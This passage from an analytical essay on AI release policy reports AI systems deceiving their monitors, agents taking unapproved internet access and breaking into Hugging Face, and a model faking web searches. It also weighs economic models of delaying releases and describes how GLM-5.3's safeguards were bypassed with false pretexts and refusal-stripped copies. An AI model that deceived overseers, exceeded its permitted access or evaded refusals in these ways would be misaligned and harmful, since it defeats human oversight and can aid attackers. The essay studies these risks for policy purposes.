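The sources also said that the most advanced internal systems sometimes gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, OpenAI's new precautions would be less reliable, because they depend heavily on reading models' reasoning. The accounts are anonymous, and it's unclear what share of the staff agrees, but two dozen people are too many to dismiss as a few disgruntled employees.

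OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Anthropic's spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. Anthropic makes its money from models it releases, so it benefits if people think withholding them achieves little. But its statement is correct, as its own incidents show.

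Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a compromise under consideration, in which companies would offer advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. That would limit what the public could do with a model, but it wouldn't reduce the risks of testing the model and using it inside the company.

### Who checks an internal model

Outsiders usually know only what the developer tells them about an internal model. Fortune (2026) reported that two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it because the investigation was continuing. OpenAI later published a long technical account and invited METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, to investigate independently.

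Anthropic also made an agreement with METR that gives METR wide access to transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. These terms are generous, but a company with more to hide could choose not to invite anyone.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said the incident proved that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). His company profits from open models, and publishing the research model's weights would hardly have made it safer. His case for outside scrutiny is stronger than his case for open release, and scrutiny doesn't require releasing the weights to everyone.

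The developer also benefits from an internal model before anyone else does. Stix and colleagues expect this advantage to compound, because a company that automates its own research can build the next model faster. The company may prefer to sell less so that it keeps more of its lead. Meanwhile, the people exposed to an accident don't share the benefits and have no say in the company's decisions.

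Many safety rules focus on the moment of release, which would leave the period before it uncovered. The legal gap may be smaller than it looks. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could usually cover more than public or commercial release, with some definitions explicitly including internal use. But a broad reading doesn't help much if no regulator knows the model exists.

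In a report, Apollo Research recommends that companies test a model for scheming, and have ways of controlling it, before they use it internally. Apollo tests models for scheming, so it has an interest in this recommendation. It also recommends that companies decide which staff may use the model and for what, with a board and a dedicated team overseeing those decisions. Selected staff and government agencies would receive information about the model's capabilities and safeguards before internal use begins, and companies and governments would plan together for emergencies.

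I expect oversight would have helped more in July than a test for scheming, since OpenAI's agents weren't hiding their reasoning and the early warning got lost inside the company. The recommendations are also addressed to the developers themselves, so they don't solve the problem of a company that ignores them. Officials in Washington have become less patient with voluntary disclosure. After the October report, they told AI companies that notifying the government of such incidents was "not optional", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

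### What keeping a model internal still achieves

Withholding a model can still lower the risk considerably. A bypass that only one user in a million would find is unlikely to turn up among a company's 5,000 employees. OpenAI could also cut off all access to its research model, which it couldn't have done if it had published the weights.

But a company has to notice a problem before it can shut anything down. OpenAI and Anthropic both had an off switch throughout their incidents. OpenAI's agents first got unapproved internet access on 26 May, nearly eight weeks before the alert that exposed them, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

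Withholding a model could even increase the danger if the developer relaxes its safeguards because the model is only used internally. A developer that keeps a model from the public but monitors it loosely, grants it broad permissions and gives it a growing share of the research reduces one set of risks while adding to another. It would do better to monitor the model at least as closely as the ones it sells.

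## Irreversible release, and whether to learn by waiting or by use

A company that regrets selling access to a model can switch off the service, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded. Many of those who want to hold frontier models back start from this difference. Their precautionary argument has four premises:

1. Nobody knows how much harm a new frontier model would do.
2. Some kinds of release are irreversible.
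3. If the developer waits, people will learn more about the harm.
4. What they learn will be worth more than the benefits they miss by waiting.

If all of these are true, the developer should wait.

Hardly anyone disputes that the harm is uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites several estimates of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put it at 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. The paper argues for such an agreement, so its authors had a reason to pick alarming figures. The estimates also cover AI as a whole, so the risk from any single release is probably far lower, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate it.

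Open weights are the clearest case of an irreversible release. MIRI (2024), the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, warned the US government that fine-tuning, better prompts and added tools can bring out abilities that nobody saw during the developer's testing. A model could therefore pass every test and still become dangerous a year later on a computer the developer doesn't control. Irreversibility matters less if people can already download an equally capable model.

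The other two premises are much more controversial, and economists have been arguing about them since long before chatbots.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In the 1970s, economists wanted to know when a government should put off a project that would destroy something irreplaceable. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. If planners build the road and later find that people value the forests more than expected, they can't get the forests back, but if they wait and find that few people care, they can still build.

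Waiting therefore has a value beyond whatever the forest provides in the meantime. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this idea, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It is zero unless there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

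Henry proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. The average of a good outcome and a terrible one may look acceptable, but it leaves out the option of waiting to find out which is coming before choosing.

Waiting is not always the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the value of the information is never negative, but the benefits of going ahead immediately can still exceed it. Later economists found that the case for delay is strongest when the choice is all or nothing, and often no longer holds when planners can choose how much to build, much as a developer can usually choose how widely to release a model.

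### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied this reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back. For example, they suggest it may be impossible to remove chatbots from secondary schools even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

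Let μ be the probability, given what people know so far, that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives at a rate of λ per year. Each quiet year is mildly good news, so μ falls over time:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

A planner who cares about everybody should switch a sector to the new technology once

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − D)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, which grow at rates g_O and g_N. α is the new technology's fit with the sector, D is the damage a disaster would do there, and η is the chance of getting stuck. ρ is the discount rate, which is how much less people value a benefit for each year they wait.

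The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the annual chance of a disaster that the sector can't escape, multiplied by the resulting loss. The sector would lose the old technology's future output and suffer damage that exceeds the new technology's output from then on.

The planner starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds riskier ones as μ falls, so adoption is typically slow at first and then speeds up. Surprisingly, if potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because its potential damage also grows faster and a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous benefits still to come.

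In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, an average of 20 years before a disaster arrives, and a 50% chance that each affected sector gets stuck with the technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

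Two features of these numbers explain much of the delay. People learn slowly, so 20 quiet years only reduce the chance of disaster from 20% to about 8%. The new technology also starts out no better than the old one, so waiting gives up no benefit at first. With the same numbers, the inequality above implies that even the safest sector should wait about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. Anyone who thinks AI is already much better than what it replaces, or that its dangers would appear within months, should expect a much shorter delay.

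Unregulated firms adopt the technology too quickly because they consider only the damage they suffer themselves. A uniform tax would slow them down but might not make sectors adopt it in the right order. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A "regulatory sandbox" could help. In Acemoglu and Lensman's version, sectors where little can go wrong may use the technology freely, while the others have to wait until a set date.

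### Gans's reply

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn equally fast however many sectors use the new technology, so they would discover that AI was disastrous even if nobody had adopted it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a reasonable simplification because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but admit that early adoption might teach people something.

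Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, built a model in which adopting AI is the only way to learn whether it is harmful (Gans 2024, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*). A planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner initially puts the probability of harm at μ. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

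Suppose adoption is reversible. A planner who adopts fully, and stops if harm appears, can expect

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b

where β is the weight on the second period. This is positive whenever μ is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb). (Gans's January 2024 draft prints the denominator with a minus sign, but his own expression gives a plus.) Without any learning, the planner should adopt only if μ is below b/d, which is a stricter condition. It can therefore make sense to adopt a technology that will probably do more harm than good in the first period, in order to find out whether to keep it.

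If adoption is irreversible, the planner has a reason to experiment and a reason to hold back. Gans compares the result with what the planner would do if nobody could learn anything:

| How people learn | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower if the planner starts out optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

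The disagreement is about whether people have to use a technology to learn about its harm. Both models have a planner who doesn't mind risk, a technology whose damage would exceed its benefits, and beliefs that grow more optimistic as long as nothing goes wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay because in their model people learn as time passes, whether or not they use the technology. Gans recommends earlier adoption, at least when it is reversible, because in his model people learn only through use.

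Fisher and Hanemann had described the same dispute in 1985. They accepted that an oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting it down. They concluded that whether people learn by developing a resource or through independent research is an empirical question, and thought that independent research was often more relevant.

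For AI, the answer depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model helps people write malicious code, but it is harder to predict how a whole school's use of chatbots will affect pupils' motivation, because that depends on how teachers and pupils adjust to each other. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess without real use.

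Fisher and Hanemann also asked how much development it takes to learn enough. If the first 10,000 users reveal nearly everything, learning is no reason to give 300 million people access. Gans himself, in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

### A worked example

Suppose a model brings a benefit of 10 per period for two periods and, with probability p, also causes harm of 100 per period. The developer can either release it irreversibly, or wait one period and learn whether it is harmful, or start with a limited release that can be revoked. The limited release brings a benefit of 4 and a tenth of the harm, and it also reveals whether the model is harmful.

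An irreversible release has a benefit of 20 and an expected harm of 200p. After waiting, the developer releases the model only if it is safe, so the developer gains 10 with probability 1 − p. A limited release is worth 4 − 10p in the first period and 10 − 10p in the second.

| Choice | Expected value | If p = 0.2 | If p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible release | 20 − 200p | −20 | 16 |
| Waiting and learning the truth | 10 − 10p | 8 | 9.8 |
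| Limited, revocable release | 14 − 20p | 10 | 13.6 |

The irreversible release is the best of the three options at a 2% risk but a very bad one at 20%. It beats the limited release only if the risk, p, is below about 3.3%. Waiting beats the limited release only if p is above 40%, because the small harm from a limited release is then too likely to justify the small benefit.

Using Gans's formula with these numbers and equal weight on both periods, a full release that the developer could revoke would be worth 20 − 110p. That is 17.8 at a 2% risk and −2 at a 20% risk. The ability to revoke a release is therefore worth a lot, but it doesn't make it wise to start with a full release.

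If waiting one period teaches the developer nothing, it can then either release the model for the remaining period or never release it. Waiting is worth 10 − 100p or zero, whichever is higher. At a 2% risk that is 8, half the value of releasing immediately. At 20% it is zero, because the developer should never release the model. The information from waiting was therefore worth 8 at a 20% risk but only 1.8 at 2%.

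Without that information, waiting is never the best choice. The limited release becomes best for any risk between about 3% and 70%, since it is the only way to learn. So the case for waiting depends heavily on what people can find out before release.

### What people can learn before release

A year's delay teaches people very little if nobody studies the model. Some formal work on AI races leaves this problem out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes that more time before deployment always brings more learning about safety.

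Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, instead treats the productivity of safety research as unknown. He models when to develop stronger AI, rather than when to release it, and defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year.

In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so researchers have to halve the risk nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's central estimate, nobody can keep both promises.

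If safety research is productive enough, delay is extremely valuable. Under one policy that puts safety research first, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% if development proceeds at full speed. These figures come from fitting the model to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they shouldn't persuade anyone who rejects those judgments. But Gan's conclusion that regulators need evidence about how productive safety research is doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

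The time can also be used for testing, though it is hard to know when to stop. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapted a method for estimating the chance that the next animal observed will belong to a species nobody has seen yet. They applied it to about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the next one had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure.

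That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance. The guarantee also holds only if testers know how their tasks differ from the ones users will bring, which is hard to know for a model with new capabilities. It covers only how often new failures appear, not how severe they are.

### What real use reveals

OpenAI's "iterative deployment", its practice of learning from successive releases, is the practical version of Gans's argument. Its supporters think real use exposes failures that laboratories miss and gives society time to adapt.

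There is good evidence that models that do well on tests can still fail in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Models can also often recognise a test, and can behave differently when they do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

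Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed a more realistic test. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer, and had the new model write its own. They used about 1.3 million conversations across several releases. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right 54% of the time on the same categories.

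The method would also have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI wasn't tracking this behaviour when it released the model. But when Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would do it, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. On average, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming no change from the previous model.

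These results suggest that developers don't entirely have to choose between learning in the laboratory and learning from use. OpenAI could run realistic tests before release because millions of people had used its earlier models. Each release can improve the tests for the next model if that model isn't too different. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

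Real use is also the easiest way to find rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. A tester would need about 30 million conversations without the failure to be 95% confident that it happens less often than once in 10 million. Users of a popular chatbot can have that many conversations very quickly, though by then the failure may already have hurt someone.

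There is less evidence that gradual release helps society adapt. Schools plausibly cope better with a series of improving chatbots than with a sudden leap, and governments may write better rules for products they have seen. But adaptation is hard to measure, and the companies that recommend iterative deployment earn money from each release, which gives them an incentive to call a release a learning exercise when they mainly want the sales. A company that was serious about learning from a release would say in advance what it hoped to learn and what result would make it withdraw the model.

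*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) uses a model in which people learn about dangers both by waiting and by pushing the technology further. It recommends a speed limit that regulators adjust as they learn, which works well however the firm learns. The paper also judges the 2023 letter asking for a pause premature in hindsight, because people have learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which haven't caused significant harm.

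That judgment is reasonable for the models people have used so far, but it is weaker evidence about future models. It also came out in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. And a good outcome doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking at the time.

### What delay costs

Waiting means losing some benefits, which supporters of delay sometimes overlook. In the worked example, the developer gives up half of the possible benefit by waiting. For some people the loss would be permanent, since a patient who dies a year before AI helps to find a cure gains nothing from a safer release later.

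In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will die eventually, and he supposes that superintelligence could greatly extend their lives. He concludes that, for their sake, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

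Bostrom's calculation counts only the interests of people who already exist. On many other views, a catastrophe that also prevented all future generations would be far worse. Bostrom stresses in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he leaves out important factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper's support for faster development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65.

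The benefits from a single AI model are also much smaller than the benefits from AI as a whole. If a company delays a slightly better chatbot by six months, people can keep using the old one. In Gan's model, under the policy that reduces the risk of catastrophe to 8%, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. That is a large loss, but it is clearly worth accepting if the risk is anywhere near what he assumes, though not if the risk is one in a million.

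### When one failure is too many

People can learn from mistakes only if they survive them, and an experiment can itself be a disaster. *Which Future* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused many deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

A limited release could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the trial in the worked example has few users but still does the full 100 of harm if the model is dangerous. The trial would then be worth 14 − 110p, or −8 at a 20% risk, while waiting would still be worth 8. The trial would beat waiting only if the risk were below 4%, rather than 40%.

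The size of the possible harm matters too. If the model could cause harm of 10,000 per period instead of 100, even a trial that limits the harm to a tenth of that is better than waiting only when the risk is below 0.4%. If the harm is human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it. This is the best objection to iterative deployment, and the evidence from ordinary chatbots doesn't resolve it, because their failures have been small enough to correct.

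MIRI argues that developers shouldn't be allowed to impose extreme risks on people who haven't consented. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of testing. It argues that because some dangers appear only in use, governments should intervene before companies build systems that pose them. Gans treats the same fact as a reason to adopt AI sooner. His conclusion makes sense when the harm is something like disrupted exams, but CFG's makes more sense when a system might escape control.

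Waiting isn't completely safe either. As the Hugging Face break-in showed, a laboratory can do real damage while trying to learn. And if a company keeps using a model internally during the delay, the worked example's assumption of zero harm in the first period doesn't hold.

Before even a limited release, a developer therefore needs good evidence that people could recover from the worst plausible failure. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting limits on risk with a margin of safety, and not leaving companies to set those limits alone. A margin makes sense because tests are likely to miss something, but no margin can cover everything. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a developer's written case for a model's safety can't rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence.

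If the worst failure looks bearable, a developer will usually learn more from a small hosted release than from another year in the laboratory. Publishing the weights is harder to justify as a way of learning, and a developer that plans to do so should first learn what it can from hosted use. Z.ai allowed two weeks for GLM-5.3, which is very little time to discover what a model can do.

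## Marginal risk: what a release adds for attackers and defenders

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks, the harm it risked depended partly on what attackers could already do without them. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. If H is the total harm from attacks over some period, and E stands for an expected value, the marginal risk is

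E(H if the developer releases the model) − E(H if it doesn't)

This can be negative, because defenders use models too.

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to break into companies. They succeed 2% of the time, and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $20 million. A new open-weight model raises their success rate to 3% and attracts newcomers, so there are now 1,500 attempts a year. The damage rises to $45 million, so the marginal risk is the extra $25 million. But if defenders use the same model to fix enough flaws to halve the success rate to 1.5%, the damage is $22.5 million and the marginal risk is $2.5 million. Laboratory tests can help to estimate the success rate, but they are little help in predicting how many newcomers will turn up or how quickly defenders will work.

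### Kapoor and colleagues' assessment

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to assess marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps:

1. **Threat:** say who might misuse the model, how, and against whom.
2. **Existing risk:** estimate how much of this harm people already cause without open models.
3. **Existing defences:** describe what already stops them, such as spam filters or laws.
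4. **Added risk:** look for evidence that the open model makes things worse, given those tools and defences.
5. **Ease of defence:** ask how well and how quickly people could respond to the added risk.
6. **Uncertainty:** state the assumptions and what could change the result.

Kapoor and colleagues tried this on two threats. They thought open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the models too. But they thought the added risk was considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image generators had made these much easier to produce and victims had few defences. They also found that much of the earlier research on misuse had skipped some of the steps. For example, a study showing that a model will explain how to grow a bacterium is little evidence of marginal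 risk until someone checks what a textbook explains.

The judgment about software flaws predates models that can write working exploits, so it needs redoing, but the steps are still useful. Developers often neglect the first step, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University. Zhang wants them to specify an attacker's technical skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing a model. These details matter because a model that adds nothing to what an intelligence agency can do may add a great deal to what an amateur can do.

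### Small increases that add up

The biggest weakness of marginal risk as a measure is that its baseline rises. Every model that a developer publishes adds to what people can already do, so the next one looks less dangerous.

Suppose a regulator approves any model that raises expected harm by less than 10%. Ten models in a row could each raise it by 9% and pass, and expected harm would then be about 2.4 times its original level. Rival developers could also justify their releases by pointing to each other's.

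Something like this may already have happened in biology. Zhang describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and other open-weight models did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. On this test, gpt-oss added little compared with the open models already available, but a great deal compared with what an amateur could have downloaded a few years earlier.

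Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2023, would show how much risk has increased across all releases since then. But it would mislead a developer deciding whether to release a single model, because holding that model back would leave the others available. A regulator needs to know the marginal risk to judge whether blocking one release would help, and the total increase to judge whether the threshold for approving releases is too lenient.

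### Tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the US government, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. But it seemed harder to hijack or trick than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

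GLM-5.3 was considerably better at attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic had announced in April. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells hosted access and loses customers when people can run a similar model themselves. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes separate tests that Irregular, a security research firm, ran on simulated networks.

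| Test | GLM-5.3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: complete exploits for known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic: taking full control of a program, on 100 random tasks | 4% | Mythos: 6%; GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3: 0% |
| Irregular: attacks with several dependent stages | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test |

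The Chrome results, 12% and 14%, are so close that the difference could easily be chance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that, in the test of taking control of programs, GLM-5.3 could do something that the open-weight Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash couldn't do at all. The comparison with those two models is more relevant to marginal risk, because a criminal without access to Mythos has to choose among the available models.

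The model also needs little human help. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash public information about two known flaws. It produced a working exploit after eight hours. The usage fees were $20.40, and the researcher spent 20 minutes on the work. However, the researcher was a professional who knew what to ask for, and anyone who had installed the fixes would have been safe from the exploit.

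Other testers broadly agree. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a longer gap. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October, which found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The American government has a national interest in the reputation of Chinese models, but Japan's result makes the findings harder to dismiss as competitors' complaints.

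Some of GLM-5.3's scores probably overstate what it can do. Z.ai announced that the model had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and Axios noted that this beat Anthropic's Fable 5. But Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that when Irregular tested the model's ability to find flaws in open-source software, code it had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. The model may do much worse on a program that nobody has studied. However, Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser, so memory can't explain all of its results.

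### Why safeguards on open weights don't bind

Someone who runs a downloaded model avoids the developer's filters, logs and account bans, and can also remove the model's trained refusals, as researchers did with Llama 2. Better training may make the refusals harder to remove, but people can try as many times as they like without being monitored. CAISI therefore warned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist clever prompts well.

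Most attackers don't need to know how to remove a model's refusals, because they can download a copy from which someone already has. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for such copies, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Several developers published such copies of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

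In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The model refused an openly malicious request, but giving it a false pretext worked 64% of the time, and using an altered copy worked every time. On two of Anthropic's three sets of harmful requests, altering the model cut its refusal rate from over 90% to about 3% and 2%, and Kumari reports that its general scientific ability stayed much the same. Irregular's testers found that the model refused none of their offensive tasks.

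The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on, but this comparison is slightly unfair to Z.ai. Nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's weights, so the 100% result mostly reflects the decision to publish GLM-5.3 rather than careless safety training. The 64% result is a fairer criticism, since Z.ai could have made the original model harder to fool. CAISI and its British counterpart found a similar weakness in Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits.

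The safest assumption in a marginal risk assessment is that a competent attacker will have the model without its refusals. The refusals still help a little because they discourage impulsive misuse by people using the standard version.

### What defenders gain

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted models such as Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, the company argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools. In a similar argument, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, said in a July letter that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. These companies sell chips and cloud computing to people who run open models.

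The best example is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. The company tried to use closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to work out what the attackers' code did. The models' safeguards wrongly classified this as an attempted attack and blocked it, CBS News reports, so the company used open-weight models instead.

Analysing an attack often looks like preparing one, so any filter strict enough to stop most attackers will also block some defenders. Vetting can solve part of this problem, but even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest level of access is a long wait when an attacker is already inside the network. A company could apply in advance, though a small one may not expect to need access.

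Open weights also let defenders work privately and keep their access to a model. A software firm, for example, may not want to upload its unpublished code. If it runs the model on its own machines, nobody can withdraw the model during an emergency.

Attackers value privacy too. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminal groups could use private agents at every stage of an attack and manage teams of them. A company that hosts a model has at least some chance of noticing this. In 2026 Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development, banned their accounts and reported them. If they had been running an open-weight model on their own computers, no company could have cut off their access.

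It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more. Zhang thinks attackers may have the advantage, since they need only one flaw while defenders have to protect everything, and experts in an early poll also leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term. But defenders can examine their own code before anyone else sees it, and one fix can protect millions of people. *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that the advantage isn't predetermined and will vary between tools.

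How much defenders gain from published weights also depends on their money and staff. A bank can have GLM-5.3 check its code every night, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used library may have neither the hardware to run the model nor the time to deal with what it finds.

### Patches and vaccines

The balance is different in biology, mainly because defence is slower. A programmer can sometimes fix a software flaw in hours and distribute the fix online the same day. In October, the security company Cloudflare put protections in place for its customers, including those who paid nothing, about nine hours before several groups disclosed two serious flaws in the programming language PHP.

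There is no equivalent for a virus. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and regulators first authorised a fully tested vaccine that December. This was a record, and most people still waited months longer for a dose. A new pathogen might spread around the world before a vaccine existed, and some diseases still have no good vaccine after decades of research.

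Cyber defence can also be slow. Many organisations take months to install a fix, and some old equipment never gets one. But they can usually disconnect a vulnerable server, whereas people can't stop breathing to avoid an airborne pathogen. Disconnecting a server costs money, but it doesn't endanger lives unless the server runs something like a hospital.

An attacker with a working exploit can use it immediately, while someone with good instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A model's answers may therefore contribute less to the danger of biological attacks than to that of cyberattacks. These obstacles are a reason to expect fewer biological attacks, but the risk is still serious because a single one could kill a very large number of people.

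Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step, ease of defence, can therefore give opposite results for the same model, depending on the threat. It is reasonable to tolerate some extra risk from a model that finds software flaws if defenders can fix the flaws quickly. Releasing a model that gave real help with a pandemic virus would be much harder to justify, and defenders would gain far less from having their own copies.

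### Filtering the training data

If people can remove a model's refusals, a developer could instead try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights, some of them on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

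The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats than unfiltered ones and performed about as well on unrelated subjects. When O'Brien, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to these threats, the filtered models were far more resistant to relearning this knowledge than models with safeguards added after ordinary training.

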